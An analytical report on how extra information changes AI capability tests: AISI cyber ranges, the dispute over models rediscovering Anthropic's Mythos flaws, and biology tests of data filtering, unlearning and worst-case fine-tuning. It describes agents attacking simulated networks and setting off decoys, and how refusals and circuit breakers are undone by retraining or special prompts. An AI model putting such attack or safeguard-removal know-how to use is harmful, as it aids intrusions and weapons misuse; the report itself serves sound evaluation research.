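The percentages fit 41 scored targets, or 123 over three runs. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded 39 times without the map, 40 times with it and 57 times when it also knew the weaknesses. One extra success is well within the variation between runs. The targets aren't independent, because an agent that fails to get one password may lose every host behind it. The best agents took nearly every target in some ranges but never got past the entry point in others.

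Claude Opus 4.7 had the largest apparent loss from the map, falling from 15.0% to 10.6%, but there is another reason to doubt that the map caused it. The model's recorded cost per task halved at level 1 and went back up at level 2, so its runs with the map seem to have been much shorter, which may explain the fall better than the map does. The model also refused to continue in 12 trials on safety grounds, and the researchers excluded those trials.

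The content of the map is a more likely reason for its small effect. The researchers' example lists the subnets and the machines that connect them, but not what software each host runs or which hosts are decoys. An agent can do little with the part of the map behind a connecting machine until it has taken over that machine, and it can then find much of the same information by scanning. The agents' main difficulty was choosing among the hosts they could already reach. According to *AgentCyberRange*, they wasted many steps on hosts with no exploitable weakness, whereas an experienced tester would have put the promising ones first.

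Network maps may still be useful to attackers, because a company network with 20,000 hosts takes much longer to scan than a test range with about 20. Scanning also makes an attacker easier to detect. Some of the ranges had decoys that raise an alarm, and in some a second AI agent played the defender and reacted to suspicious activity. The attacking agents repeatedly set off the decoys and left warnings in the logs. With a good map, an attacker could skip much of the scanning and might stay unnoticed for longer. However, the score counts only captured hosts, so it would not reward an agent for being stealthier unless it also captured more hosts.

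The details about weaknesses given at level 2 vary greatly in how hard they are to get. Catalogue numbers are public, but knowing in advance which host has which flaw takes inside information, and the location of a leaked password is close to a partial solution. The agents got all of these together, so the 13.8 points can't be divided among them. Level 2 also gives the addresses of the vulnerable hosts, so an agent without the map would still have much of what it needs from it.

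The time limit may also affect scores. GLM-5.1 and Kimi-2.6 averaged more than 100 minutes per network at every level, against a limit of 120. Some of their runs probably ran out of time, so a hint that saves an hour of searching could raise a slow model's score even if the model could have found the information itself with more time.

### Documents the agent has to find for itself

In one of the ranges, the target documentation is inside the network and the agent has to steal it. The intended route begins with a company wiki, an internal website where employees keep notes and instructions. An agent that takes over the wiki can find a password there for the company's code store, read the source code of another application, and find a flaw that lets it take over the next machine. None of the six agents completed this route at level 0. They broke into the wiki, which is a substantial achievement,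 but did not search it systematically for passwords and internal knowledge.

PentestGPT-V2 also failed, even though it is an agent program built specifically for security testing. It could scan the network and test for flaws, but it did not search for the passwords it needed later.

The models can do this kind of search in principle. In another range, GPT-5.5 took over a reporting server, searched its database and found an administrator's password for a second application. It used the password to get into the next part of the network, where it found a key that gave it full control of another machine. Later in the run it failed to get a password from a third machine and never finished the route. A database with a few tables is also easier to search than a wiki where one useful line may be somewhere in hundreds of pages of meeting notes.

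An agent can have access to documentation and get nothing from it, as the wiki shows. When a tester supplies the one relevant page, the agent doesn't have to realize that documents might help, find them and pick out the useful part. A human attacker could do that work for it by reading the wiki and passing on the password. A test with supplied documents therefore fairly imitates a person and a model working together, but it overestimates what an agent could do alone.

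In some cyber range tests, OpenAI has given models more help than a list of weaknesses. For its 2025 system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models), including the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, it tested models unaided, with hints or with partial solution code. Few attackers would have such code for a particular network, so a model's failure with the code is more informative than its success.

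### Starting inside the network

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the best-known range of this kind, "The Last Ones", which simulates a 32-step attack on a company network across four subnets and about 20 hosts. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete it.

AISI explicitly directs the model to attack and gives it access to the network. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the agent starts without credentials and has to find flaws, steal credentials and move from machine to machine until it reaches a protected database. The agent starts with almost no information, but it is already inside the network, and getting in may be a large part of the work in a real attack.

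In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished in 2 of 10. The completion rates rose again in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026:

| Model | "The Last Ones" completed |
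|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |

These rates are imprecise because each model made only ten attempts. The 95% confidence interval is about 26% to 88% for six successes and about 7% to 65% for three, so the models' ranking could be due to chance. The newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

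AISI let the models use up to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, and performance was still improving with more tokens at that limit. A full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so ten attempts would cost less than a day of an expert's time. An attacker can therefore make up for some of their missing inside information by trying repeatedly. This works best in networks like "The Last Ones", which has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

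In one case from the same AISI analysis, giving the model information would have helped the testers. GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 on average and then stalled. AISI points out that testers can't tell from such a record whether a model lacks the technical skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. A tester could give the stalled agent the result of that one step, such as the password it needed, and let it continue. If it then completed another ten steps, it had lacked only something narrow that a human helper could supply.

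By the end of 2026, the strongest models no longer needed such help on a much harder range. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated research company with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted attack route. The agents had to take administrative control of the research part of the network. They were told only this objective, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). They started on a machine with standard attack tools and had no credentials for the company's systems. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 of its completed runs. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had treated as highly capable in cybersecurity in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), failed every time.

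These agents had less information than most attackers would. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI had switched off the internet, so the agents couldn't look up a manual or a public notice. They worked out how the services behaved by experiment and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. A map or a list of weaknesses might have shortened the runs, but it could not have raised the success rate, which was already 100%.

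The agents had more access than AISI had intended. A mistake in the router's configuration let them make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, so they could reach protected services without first breaking into the machines at its edge. The network was also small and lacked the real users, cloud services and forgotten old systems that would make reconnaissance harder in a real company. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and there was no security team to respond. For the next version, AISI plans to test one starting position outside the network and one inside it, which would show how much of the result depended on the agents' access.

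## The dispute over showing models the vulnerable code

In the simulated networks, testers decide what an agent knows about its target. But when Anthropic used a new model to search real software for unknown flaws in early 2026, nobody could tell it what the flaws were. The company then published a few of them, and other companies soon tested cheaper models on those flaws, in some cases showing the model only the faulty piece of code. Many of the cheaper models recognised the flaws. How much this proves depends on how much of the work of finding the flaws the testers did by choosing the code.

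### What Anthropic announced

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to finish AISI's simulated attack on a company network. Only selected partners got access, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including thousands they rate as high or critical in severity.

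Outsiders could check very little of this, because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched. For some of these, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, so that it can later prove it had the reports in April, though not that they are correct. Contractors reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

Most of the later argument concerns two flaws that Anthropic did describe, both in free operating systems. The 17-year-old FreeBSD flaw is in code that copies network data into a fixed-size block of memory without checking that it fits. An outsider can use the flaw to take full control of a server. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw lets an outsider crash a machine, and finding it requires working out what happens when a counter wraps around. Carlini and colleagues call the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward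 and the OpenBSD one quite subtle.

To search for vulnerabilities, Anthropic's researchers put a project's source code and a running copy of the program on an isolated system. The model ranked the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and the researchers assigned each agent a different file, starting with the most promising. Each agent received a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability, and it could read the code and run the program to test its suspicions. Another copy of the model then checked whether each reported flaw was real and important.

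The agents had no description of any flaw, as at CyberGym's code-only level, and each started from a file chosen using the model's own ranking. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run it would be.

### AISLE's isolated functions

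AISLE, a company that runs its own AI system for finding and repairing flaws, responded with a test of small or cheap models. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, says he isolated the vulnerable functions (named blocks of code that each do one job) and sent each to the models in a single request, without tools. For FreeBSD, he also told the models that the function handles login data from the network, and that the sender controls the length of that data. All eight models reported the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time.

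The OpenBSD results varied far more, even though Fort's prompts often contained hints such as advice to consider wraparound. GPT-OSS-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, explained the flaw in full and proposed essentially the official fix. Kimi K2 explained the flaw only in part. Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code "robust to such scenarios".

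Fort tested the models on both the vulnerable and repaired versions of the FreeBSD function on 9 April, after a reader pointed out that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability in the repaired one. The table covers the six models with three runs on each version and includes his grades for their OpenBSD answers.

| Model | Flaw reported in vulnerable FreeBSD code | Flaw reported in patched FreeBSD code | OpenBSD grade |
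|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | A+ |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | F |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | D |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | C |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | A− |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | B− |

These six models reported the FreeBSD flaw in all 18 runs on the vulnerable code, but they also raised false alarms in 12 of 18 runs on the patched code. A seventh, Gemma 4 31B, raised a false alarm in its only run. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would also have found the flaw every time. The six models were only 1.5 times as likely to report a flaw when it was there as when it was not. A reviewer who initially thought a flaw 50% likely should therefore have raised that estimate only to 60% after seeing such a report.

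Fort accepts that his prompt probably encouraged the models to look for vulnerabilities. He takes the false alarms as evidence for his main claim that the system around a model, with its stages for checking and sorting reports, matters more than the model.

### From one function to a whole file

Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested how much the narrowing had helped. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), the company gave five models either the whole file or only the vulnerable function, with eight runs for each flaw and condition. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus.

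When given whole files, the models named the right function as their main finding in 2 of 40 runs on FreeBSD and 1 of 40 on OpenBSD. When given only the FreeBSD function, every model except DeepSeek identified the problem in at least seven of its eight runs. Semgrep's text and tables are inconsistent about DeepSeek. When given only the OpenBSD function, four of the five models usually noticed part of the flaw, but only 4 of 40 runs included all three elements of the explanation, and in at least one of those the model still concluded that the code was safe.

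Semgrep's summary understates how well the models did in its own tests. It says that none of the models find the two flaws without "extremely revealing hints", yet most of them recognised the FreeBSD flaw from the function alone. None got full marks in that condition, but full marks required the maximum size of the overflow, which depends on a limit set outside the function. Semgrep also says that models reliably find the flaws when given a precise description of how the flaws work, but it publishes no scores of its own for this condition. It puts AISLE's test in this category, which fits AISLE's wraparound hint better than its FreeBSD prompt. The FreeBSD prompt explained where the data came from but did not mention the missing check.

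Eight runs per model is also a small number compared with Anthropic's thousand. Claude Opus 4.6 never found the OpenBSD flaw when given the whole file, but zero successes in eight runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 31% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). Even if the true rate were a tenth of that, a hundred runs on the file would probably find the flaw.

A tester can also let the model narrow down the code. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, testers chose the file, the model divided it into chunks, and a separate agent examined each chunk with access to the rest of the code. The FreeBSD function was in chunk 30 of 42. Claude Opus 4.6 found the FreeBSD and OpenBSD flaws in all three runs, although it had failed on the whole OpenBSD file in Semgrep's test. GPT-5.4 found the FreeBSD flaw three times but never found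 the OpenBSD flaw. Both models only partly explained two further flaws, in the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL. Vidoc, which also sells security software, gives no count of false alarms from the other chunks.

David and Gervais (2026), in *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, ran a more controlled test at University College London, using six flaws linked to Mythos. Three models were given the right file and tools for searching it, but no hints, and found the target in only 6 of 54 attempts. They often settled early on another plausible candidate in the same file. Each stage of an attempt was limited to 15 minutes and 30 tool calls, so longer searches might have done better. The model the paper calls Claude Opus 4.7 has the technical identifier of Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, so its single success may be weak evidence about newer models.

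| Test | What the model got | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort | The function, with context or hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 models in full |
| Semgrep | The function | 31 to 35 of 40 runs | 4 of 40 runs in full |
| Vidoc Security | The file, in chunks chosen by the model | 6 of 6 runs | 3 of 6 runs |
| David and Gervais | The file, with search tools | 4 of 9 runs | 0 of 9 runs |
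| Semgrep | The file | 2 of 40 runs | 1 of 40 runs, in part |

The tests use different models and marking rules, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Semgrep's two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in the amount of code.

### Who did the hard part?

Critics such as Semgrep object that AISLE isolated the vulnerable code before asking the models to find the flaw. Fort concedes that his results are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous scan. But he argues that any well-designed search system narrows the context to a similar degree before analyzing code in detail, and that Anthropic's system did so by ranking files.

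The comparison with Anthropic is limited. According to David and Gervais, the OpenBSD file has 4,461 lines and the faulty routine has 179, so an agent that started with the file had to search about 25 times as much code as a model that got the routine. The hint about wraparound narrowed the search further. A scanner could ask about wraparound wherever a program compares counters, but AISLE asked about it in a function where the testers already knew it mattered.

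Still, an attacker doesn't need inside information to isolate a function in open-source software. A short program can split the whole project into functions and send each one to a model. Showing the model a single function gives away part of the answer only if someone chose that function because they knew it was vulnerable. A fair version of AISLE's test would also send the model all the functions that aren't vulnerable and count how many of those it reported as vulnerable.

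AISLE, Semgrep and Anthropic all have a commercial interest in this dispute. AISLE would benefit if customers believed that the system matters more than the model, and Semgrep would benefit if they believed that models need conventional code analysis to choose their targets. Anthropic would benefit from a reputation for having a uniquely capable model. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough computing capacity to serve customers. AISLE did publish its transcripts and the embarrassing results on patched code, and Semgrep published its scores for each run, so readers can check at least some of their claims.

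### AISLE scans a whole kernel

In *System Over Model*, Fort tried to answer the objection by scanning the kernels, or core programs, of the FreeBSD and OpenBSD operating systems without telling the scanner where to look. For each file, a cheap model writes a briefing on what the code does and where outside data enters. The scanner then uses a second request to look for flaws, followed by several more rounds meant to remove false reports. The prompts include worked examples of common memory errors, so the scanner does get some general expertise.

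The FreeBSD scan used GPT-5.4-nano, then OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model, and covered about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines. Hundreds of findings passed the scanner's checks. Fort sorted them by confidence and reviewed the top 30 to 40 with coding assistants. Some were real, including one that a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed and a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still under investigation. Both kernel scans and all related tests cost less than $100. A very cheap model can therefore find new flaws in a large, well-maintained project when a system gives it every file.

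The evidence that the scanner would have found Anthropic's flaw is weaker. Fort tested this by running six models on the single file known to contain the flaw. They found it in 13 of 18 runs, and falsely reported it in only 1 of 18 runs on the patched file. He argues that scanning any folder that includes this file would give the same result, because the scanner treats each file separately. That may be true of detection, but a person would then have had to notice the report among hundreds of others, and Fort does not say how high it would have ranked. The false alarm count includes only reports of this particular flaw, so a model could make other mistakes about the patched file without those counting as false alarms. Fort does not report finding the OpenBSD flaw this way.

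An outside test shows how a real report can get lost among false alarms. In *System Over Model, Tested*, clearbluejar ran the scanner on about 50 files, including the FreeBSD one, with two models that run on a home computer. Gemma 4 31B produced 30 final findings. Only one was a real defect, and it was not the target. The model found the target in all 17 further scans of the vulnerable file, so the initial miss was bad luck. The false alarms were a more persistent problem. An extra stage asked the same model whether an attacker could reach each suspected flaw. This stage cut the 30 findings to five and kept the target in all five separate checks. The author sells a course on building such systems.

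At 30 findings per 50 files, a scan of 35,000 files would produce 21,000 findings, and the extra stage would still leave 3,500. The real totals could be much lower, since these 50 files handle network data and probably look more suspicious than most.

### Counting the false alarms

Suppose a project has 20,000 functions and exactly one contains a flaw. A scanner always detects the flaw, but also reports a share *f* of the 19,999 sound functions. The expected number of false alarms is

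*19,999 × f.*

| False-positive rate | False alarms | Reports that are real | Reviewing time at 10 minutes per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | About 6,600 | 1 in about 6,600 | 1,100 hours |
| 1% | About 200 | 1 in about 200 | 33 hours |
| 0.01% | About 2 | 1 in about 3 | Half an hour |

Qwen3 32B's rate on the patched FreeBSD function was 33%, the second-best of the six models. Larger models have the problem too. The frontier models in *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) had false-positive rates of 15% to 46% on single functions, which would mean 3,000 to 9,200 false alarms here.

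GPT-OSS-120b raised no false alarms in three runs on the patched function, but three runs are too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. If the true rate were 63%, there would still be about a 5% chance (0.37³) of no false alarms in three independent runs, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the rate is 63%. To show that the rate is below 1%, a tester would have to test the model on about 300 sound functions without a single false alarm, and to show that it is below 0.01%, about 30,000. These would have to be different functions, because repeated runs on one function provide little evidence about the others.

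Patched functions are unusually hard to tell from vulnerable ones because the two look almost the same. De Wachter, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Look Here, Then Decide*, tested this with a model of about four billion parameters. Given one vulnerable and one harmless function, the model scored the vulnerable one higher 73% of the time. This fell to 56%, barely above the 50% expected by chance, when the harmless function was the patched version of the same code. False-alarm rates measured on patched code may therefore overstate the rate in an ordinary scan.

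A reviewer can also use the scores to decide what to read first. De Wachter and colleagues, who work for security companies, tried this on 75 publicly known flaws, after conventional programs had picked out the suspicious functions. The vulnerable function ranked in the top 25 for its project in 21% of cases, 1.4 times as often as in random order. The gain is modest, and a function is left out of the ranking if the conventional programs miss it.

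Running the program removes far more of the false positives. Anthropic's agents could try to trigger a suspected memory error while a standard tool checked for invalid memory access. Carlini and colleagues report no false positives so far among the FFmpeg flaws confirmed this way. AISLE's models had no such check, although they got much more help than Mythos Preview in finding the code. The check doesn't work for logic flaws, such as a login page that accepts the wrong person, because they don't crash the program.

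### When context is enough

Showing models only the vulnerable function removed most of the difficulty of finding the FreeBSD flaw. Several models that missed it in the whole file recognised it in the function alone, as did very small models. Models still differed in whether they could recognise the OpenBSD flaw after AISLE gave them the function, so knowing where to look was only part of the difficulty. Nobody in these re-runs tested Mythos Preview on the same isolated or patched functions, so the results cannot show whether it would have made fewer mistakes than the cheap models.

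The system around a model can also matter as much as the choice of model. In Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol found 6.5 times as large a share of the known flaws with the best of three systems as with the worst. The test covered one type of flaw, which lets a user reach other people's data by changing an identifier. Mythos found 20 of 144 such flaws, fewer than most of the other models, but it ran inside an Anthropic product that looks for many types of flaw, and Semgrep marked its answers by a different method. The result therefore doesn't show how much was due to the model and how much to the product. One of the other systems tested was Semgrep's own.

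Anthropic's main worry was the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks, rather than its ability to find them, as Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*. AISLE asked its models how somebody might exploit the FreeBSD flaw and got plausible answers, but nobody tested them by running an attack.

Anthropic compared how well two of its own models could turn the same known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. According to Carlini and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced one 181 times. The target was a test version of Firefox without some of the browser's usual defences, and no one outside Anthropic has verified the numbers. If they are right, an attacker who already knew about these flaws would have got very little help from Opus 4.6 in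 exploiting them.

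## Papers, protocols and web search in biology tests

The cheap models in AISLE's test could recognise the FreeBSD flaw because the function they were shown contained nearly everything they needed. A biology paper can likewise supply nearly everything a model needs to answer a question about a virus. Some developers now leave dangerous biology out of a model's training data. A closed-book test of such a model will look reassuring, but it doesn't show what happens when a user pastes the missing paper into the prompt or lets the model search for it.

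### Models that never read the papers

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove biology with possible weapons uses. The models are small, with 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and each trained on 550 billion tokens. They share one design, so differences between them should come mainly from the filter.

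To build the filters, the researchers had another language model list the key terms in 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. The strong filter dropped every training document that contained at least two of the terms, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. The weak filter worked the same way in the main stage, but in the final stage a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back, so the filter removed only 4.96%.

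The closed-book test used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. The set is easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore made two harder versions. For the first, they removed the questions that three other models could guess from the options alone, which left 868. The second has 1,076 questions and never shows the model the options together. Instead, the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each one. Random guessing would score about 25% on either version.

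| Model | Multiple choice | Options scored separately | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The strongly filtered model scored at chance when it couldn't compare the answer options. On the multiple-choice version, it scored 10.4 points above chance, compared with 18 for the unfiltered model, perhaps because the options still contain clues. The filter lowered scores by only 8 to 12 points because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with; the researchers stopped training it once it reached 50% on the original WMDP-Bio.

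### The same questions with the abstract attached

For the open-book test, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts from the same collection of sensitive papers and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. An expert should be able to answer each question without help, while a non-expert should find it hard alone but trivial with the abstract. Each question could then be given to a model either alone or with the abstract it came from, but not with the whole paper.

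With the abstracts, filtered and unfiltered models alike did well. O'Brien and colleagues plot the scores in a chart and conclude that filtering cannot stop a model from using harmful information in its prompt. One way to express how much of the filter's effect the text undoes is

*share undone = 1 − (open-book gap ÷ closed-book gap),*

where each gap is the unfiltered model's score minus the filtered model's score. In an invented example, a gap of 12 points without the abstract and 3 points with it would mean that the abstract had undone 75% of the effect. O'Brien and colleagues don't calculate this share, but their description suggests that the abstract undid most of the effect.

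The design makes that result likely. If a non-expert can easily answer a question by reading the abstract, almost any model that reads well will get it right, whatever it learned in training. The experiment therefore shows that the filtered models could still read biology, but not that they could use a paper to work out something it doesn't state, such as how to adapt a method to a different organism. Testing that would require questions whose answers depend on two papers, or on one paper and some background knowledge.

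The testers also picked the right abstract for every question. The value of the filter in practice thus depends on *q*, the chance that an attacker has the right document. With *s₀* and *s₁* again standing for the success rates without and with it, the filter lowers an attacker's overall success rate by

*(1 − q) × (fall in s₀) + q × (fall in s₁).*

Suppose a filter lowers *s₀*, the success rate without the right paper, by 20 percentage points and leaves *s₁*, the rate with it, unchanged. The overall success rate then falls by 2 points for attackers who have the right paper nine times in ten, and by 18 points for those who have it one time in ten. Most published papers are easy to download, so *q*, the probability of having the right one, depends largely on whether the attacker can tell which paper matters.

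O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model that can search for harmful information probably gives limited uplift, because a person could use the same search tool without the model. This is a good argument for questions like theirs, which a non-expert can answer after reading one abstract. It is weaker when the answer is spread over forty papers that the person can't follow, because a model that reads and explains them does much more than a search engine.

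One safeguard, circuit breaking, did make the abstracts less useful. It is further training that scrambles a model's internal processing of text on a chosen subject. Filtered models with this training were worse at finding the answer even when it was in the text they were given. But when the researchers used circuit breaking without filtering, retraining on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly weakened it. No model's safeguards held up when the researchers retrained the model on the sensitive documents and also supplied the abstract. Anyone who downloads a model can attempt such retraining, though they need suitable documents and some skill.

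O'Brien and colleagues think the filter's weakness could be useful for models that stay on a company's own servers. The company could train a model without the sensitive papers, then let trusted biologists connect it to a database that contains them, while other users get the model without the database. Evaluators would have to test the model with and without the database, because a closed-book score would apply only to the version without it.

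### Why removing knowledge may not be enough

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues predicted this problem a year earlier in *UnUnlearning* (2024), a conceptual paper from Google DeepMind without experiments. *Unlearning* means removing knowledge from a model that has already learned it. Ideally, the result is indistinguishable from a model never trained on the data, which is called exact unlearning. The researchers argue that even exact unlearning would not be enough to stop misuse.

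In their illustration, a model has learned that a cat has ears, eyes and a tail, that a tiger is a big striped cat, and that a zebra is big and striped and gallops. A developer removes every trace of "tiger" but must leave the concepts "big", "striped" and "cat", because permitted subjects such as zebras depend on them. If a user then writes that a tiger is a big striped cat, the model can reason about tigers again. Removing the underlying concepts too would make the model worse at answering harmless questions.

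In symbols, if *M* is the original model, *M̂* the model after unlearning and *X* the removed material, the claim is that

*M(X) ≈ M̂(prompt + X).*

With the right prompt, the altered model behaves roughly as the original did. How closely it matches depends on how well it learns from its prompt. Shumailov and colleagues accept that models can't solve some tasks from a description alone.

The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* are close to the ideal case for this argument, since they never trained on most of the sensitive material. But the experiment tests only the easier half of the claim, because the abstracts contained the answers. In the tiger example, the user supplies a definition and the model has to work out the rest. The user also has to know that definition, so the argument applies most clearly to attackers who already have some expertise or have found a document that supplies it.

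Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need to filter what goes into a model and what comes out. They expect such filters to be imperfect, because a request can look harmless until somebody combines it with others. A malicious user may even learn from a refusal which recipe is worth pursuing. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post about the filtering study, points out that refusal training and input filters are plausible safeguards only when users must go through a service the developer monitors, which is not the case for models that anyone can download.

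### What training adds when the passage is there

*NanoKnow* (Gu, Jedidi and Lin, 2026) measures how much better a model uses a document when the facts were already in its training data, which neither of the works above does. It uses general-knowledge questions and nanochat, a family of small models whose entire training data is public. Gu, Jedidi and Lin searched the 97 million web documents in that data for the answers to two standard sets of questions, and used another model to check that the documents they found actually answered the questions.

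One of the sets, SQuAD, has 10,570 questions about Wikipedia passages. The training data contained the answers to about 71% of them. A model with 1.9 billion parameters, answering closed-book, gave the exact answer to only 1.5% of the rest, which suggests that the sorting worked. The table shows the SQuAD results for one of the largest models, which has 2.2 billion parameters.

| What the model had | Exact match | Correct according to another model |
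|---|---|---|
| Answer in training data, no passage | 16.7% | 22.8% |
| Answer in training data, passage from a web page | 51.2% | 58.7% |
| Answer in training data, original passage | 72.1% | 77.9% |
| Answer not in training data, original passage | 61.0% | 73.7% |

Supplying the passage made far more difference than training on the answer. Training on the answer still added 11 points by exact match, but only 4 when another model judged the answers. Across the five models with at least 1.9 billion parameters, the gain was 10 to 13 points by exact match and 4 to 6 when judged by the other model. Much of the apparent benefit of training may therefore come from wording the answer in the expected way.

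Even the smaller figure may not be entirely due to training, because facts that don't appear in 97 million educational web pages could also be harder to recognise in a passage. *Deep Ignorance* avoids this problem by putting the same questions to filtered and unfiltered models. Repeating that experiment with harder open-book questions would better show how much a biology filter still protects once the paper is available.

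Scores were about 20 points higher with the original SQuAD passages than with the web pages. Gu and colleagues compare the web pages to a textbook and the original passages to an answer booklet. The abstracts in *Deep Ignorance* are also like an answer booklet, because each question came from its own abstract. A user who relies on whatever a search returns should expect a smaller gain.

Search results also contain irrelevant material. On a set of real Google queries, one of the 1.9-billion-parameter models got 49% right with the correct passage, 45% when Gu and colleagues added one irrelevant passage and 38% when they added four. An irrelevant passage alone lowered the score to 19%, from 23% with no passage. Models with 561 million parameters scored about 2% on those queries even with the correct passage. A model needs some reading ability to use a document, so supplied papers may matter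 more as models improve from a very low level. The models people use today are far larger than nanochat and probably less easily distracted.

### OpenAI's unequal comparison

Developers more often supply information through a browser than by attaching a paper. With a browser, the model chooses the documents, which is closer to what most users would do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that browsing substantially improved scores on biology risk tests in earlier OpenAI work, including tests of its deep research tool.

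In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and that later did well in AISLE's code test. Before the release, the company's researchers tested how dangerous an attacker could make it. They trained a version that no longer refused harmful requests, gave it more practice with a web browser and trained it on biology tasks. They attribute most of its improvement in biology to the browser and the absence of refusals. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so the trained version's higher score doesn't show how much search helped.

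The same approach helped much less with hacking. The researchers also trained a cyber version with a browser, but it didn't try to browse in 74% of its attempts at hacking puzzles, and browsing turned up something useful in only 4%. The researchers had blocked sites with published solutions, but an attacker facing a new target wouldn't find a published solution either. Unlike biology questions, which often depend on a published fact, hacking puzzles usually depend on the details of one program.

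OpenAI also wanted to know whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other downloadable models. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) compares the release with DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. In one test, models answer long questions about five stages of creating a biological threat. Only OpenAI's models had a browser for this test. The three rivals also had no extra training of the kind OpenAI gave its worst-case version, though the testers used special prompts to get around the rivals' refusals.

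This looks like an unfair test in OpenAI's favour, but for the claim OpenAI was making it works the other way. Let *O* be the score of OpenAI's model and *C* the score of the best competitor, with a subscript 1 for browsing and 0 for no browsing. What the release adds for a user with internet access is *O₁ − C₁*. The published comparison gives

*O₁ − C₀ = (O₁ − C₁) + (C₁ − C₀).*

Because the rival models had no browser, the comparison overstates the capability that OpenAI's model adds by whatever they would have gained from one. This makes OpenAI's claim that the addition was small more convincing, since if the rivals came close without a browser, they would probably have come closer with one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimate the rivals' worst-case capabilities and that most differences in set-up favour their own model.

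If OpenAI had instead claimed that gpt-oss was much better at biology than its rivals, the bias would have been a serious problem, because nobody could have told how much of the lead came from the model and how much from the browser. The bias also makes the rivals look safer than they are to anyone who judges them by the same chart.

Taking the browser away from everyone doesn't settle the matter. Wallace and colleagues did this with the released version of gpt-oss and found that on most tests some existing downloadable model scored at or near its level. But OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to use a browser, and that skill is part of what it released. If gpt-oss gains more from browsing than its rivals do, a comparison without browsers hides some of the added risk. Invented scores show how far apart the answers can be:

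| | No browser | Browser |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model | 40% | 52% |
| Best competitor | 41% | 47% |
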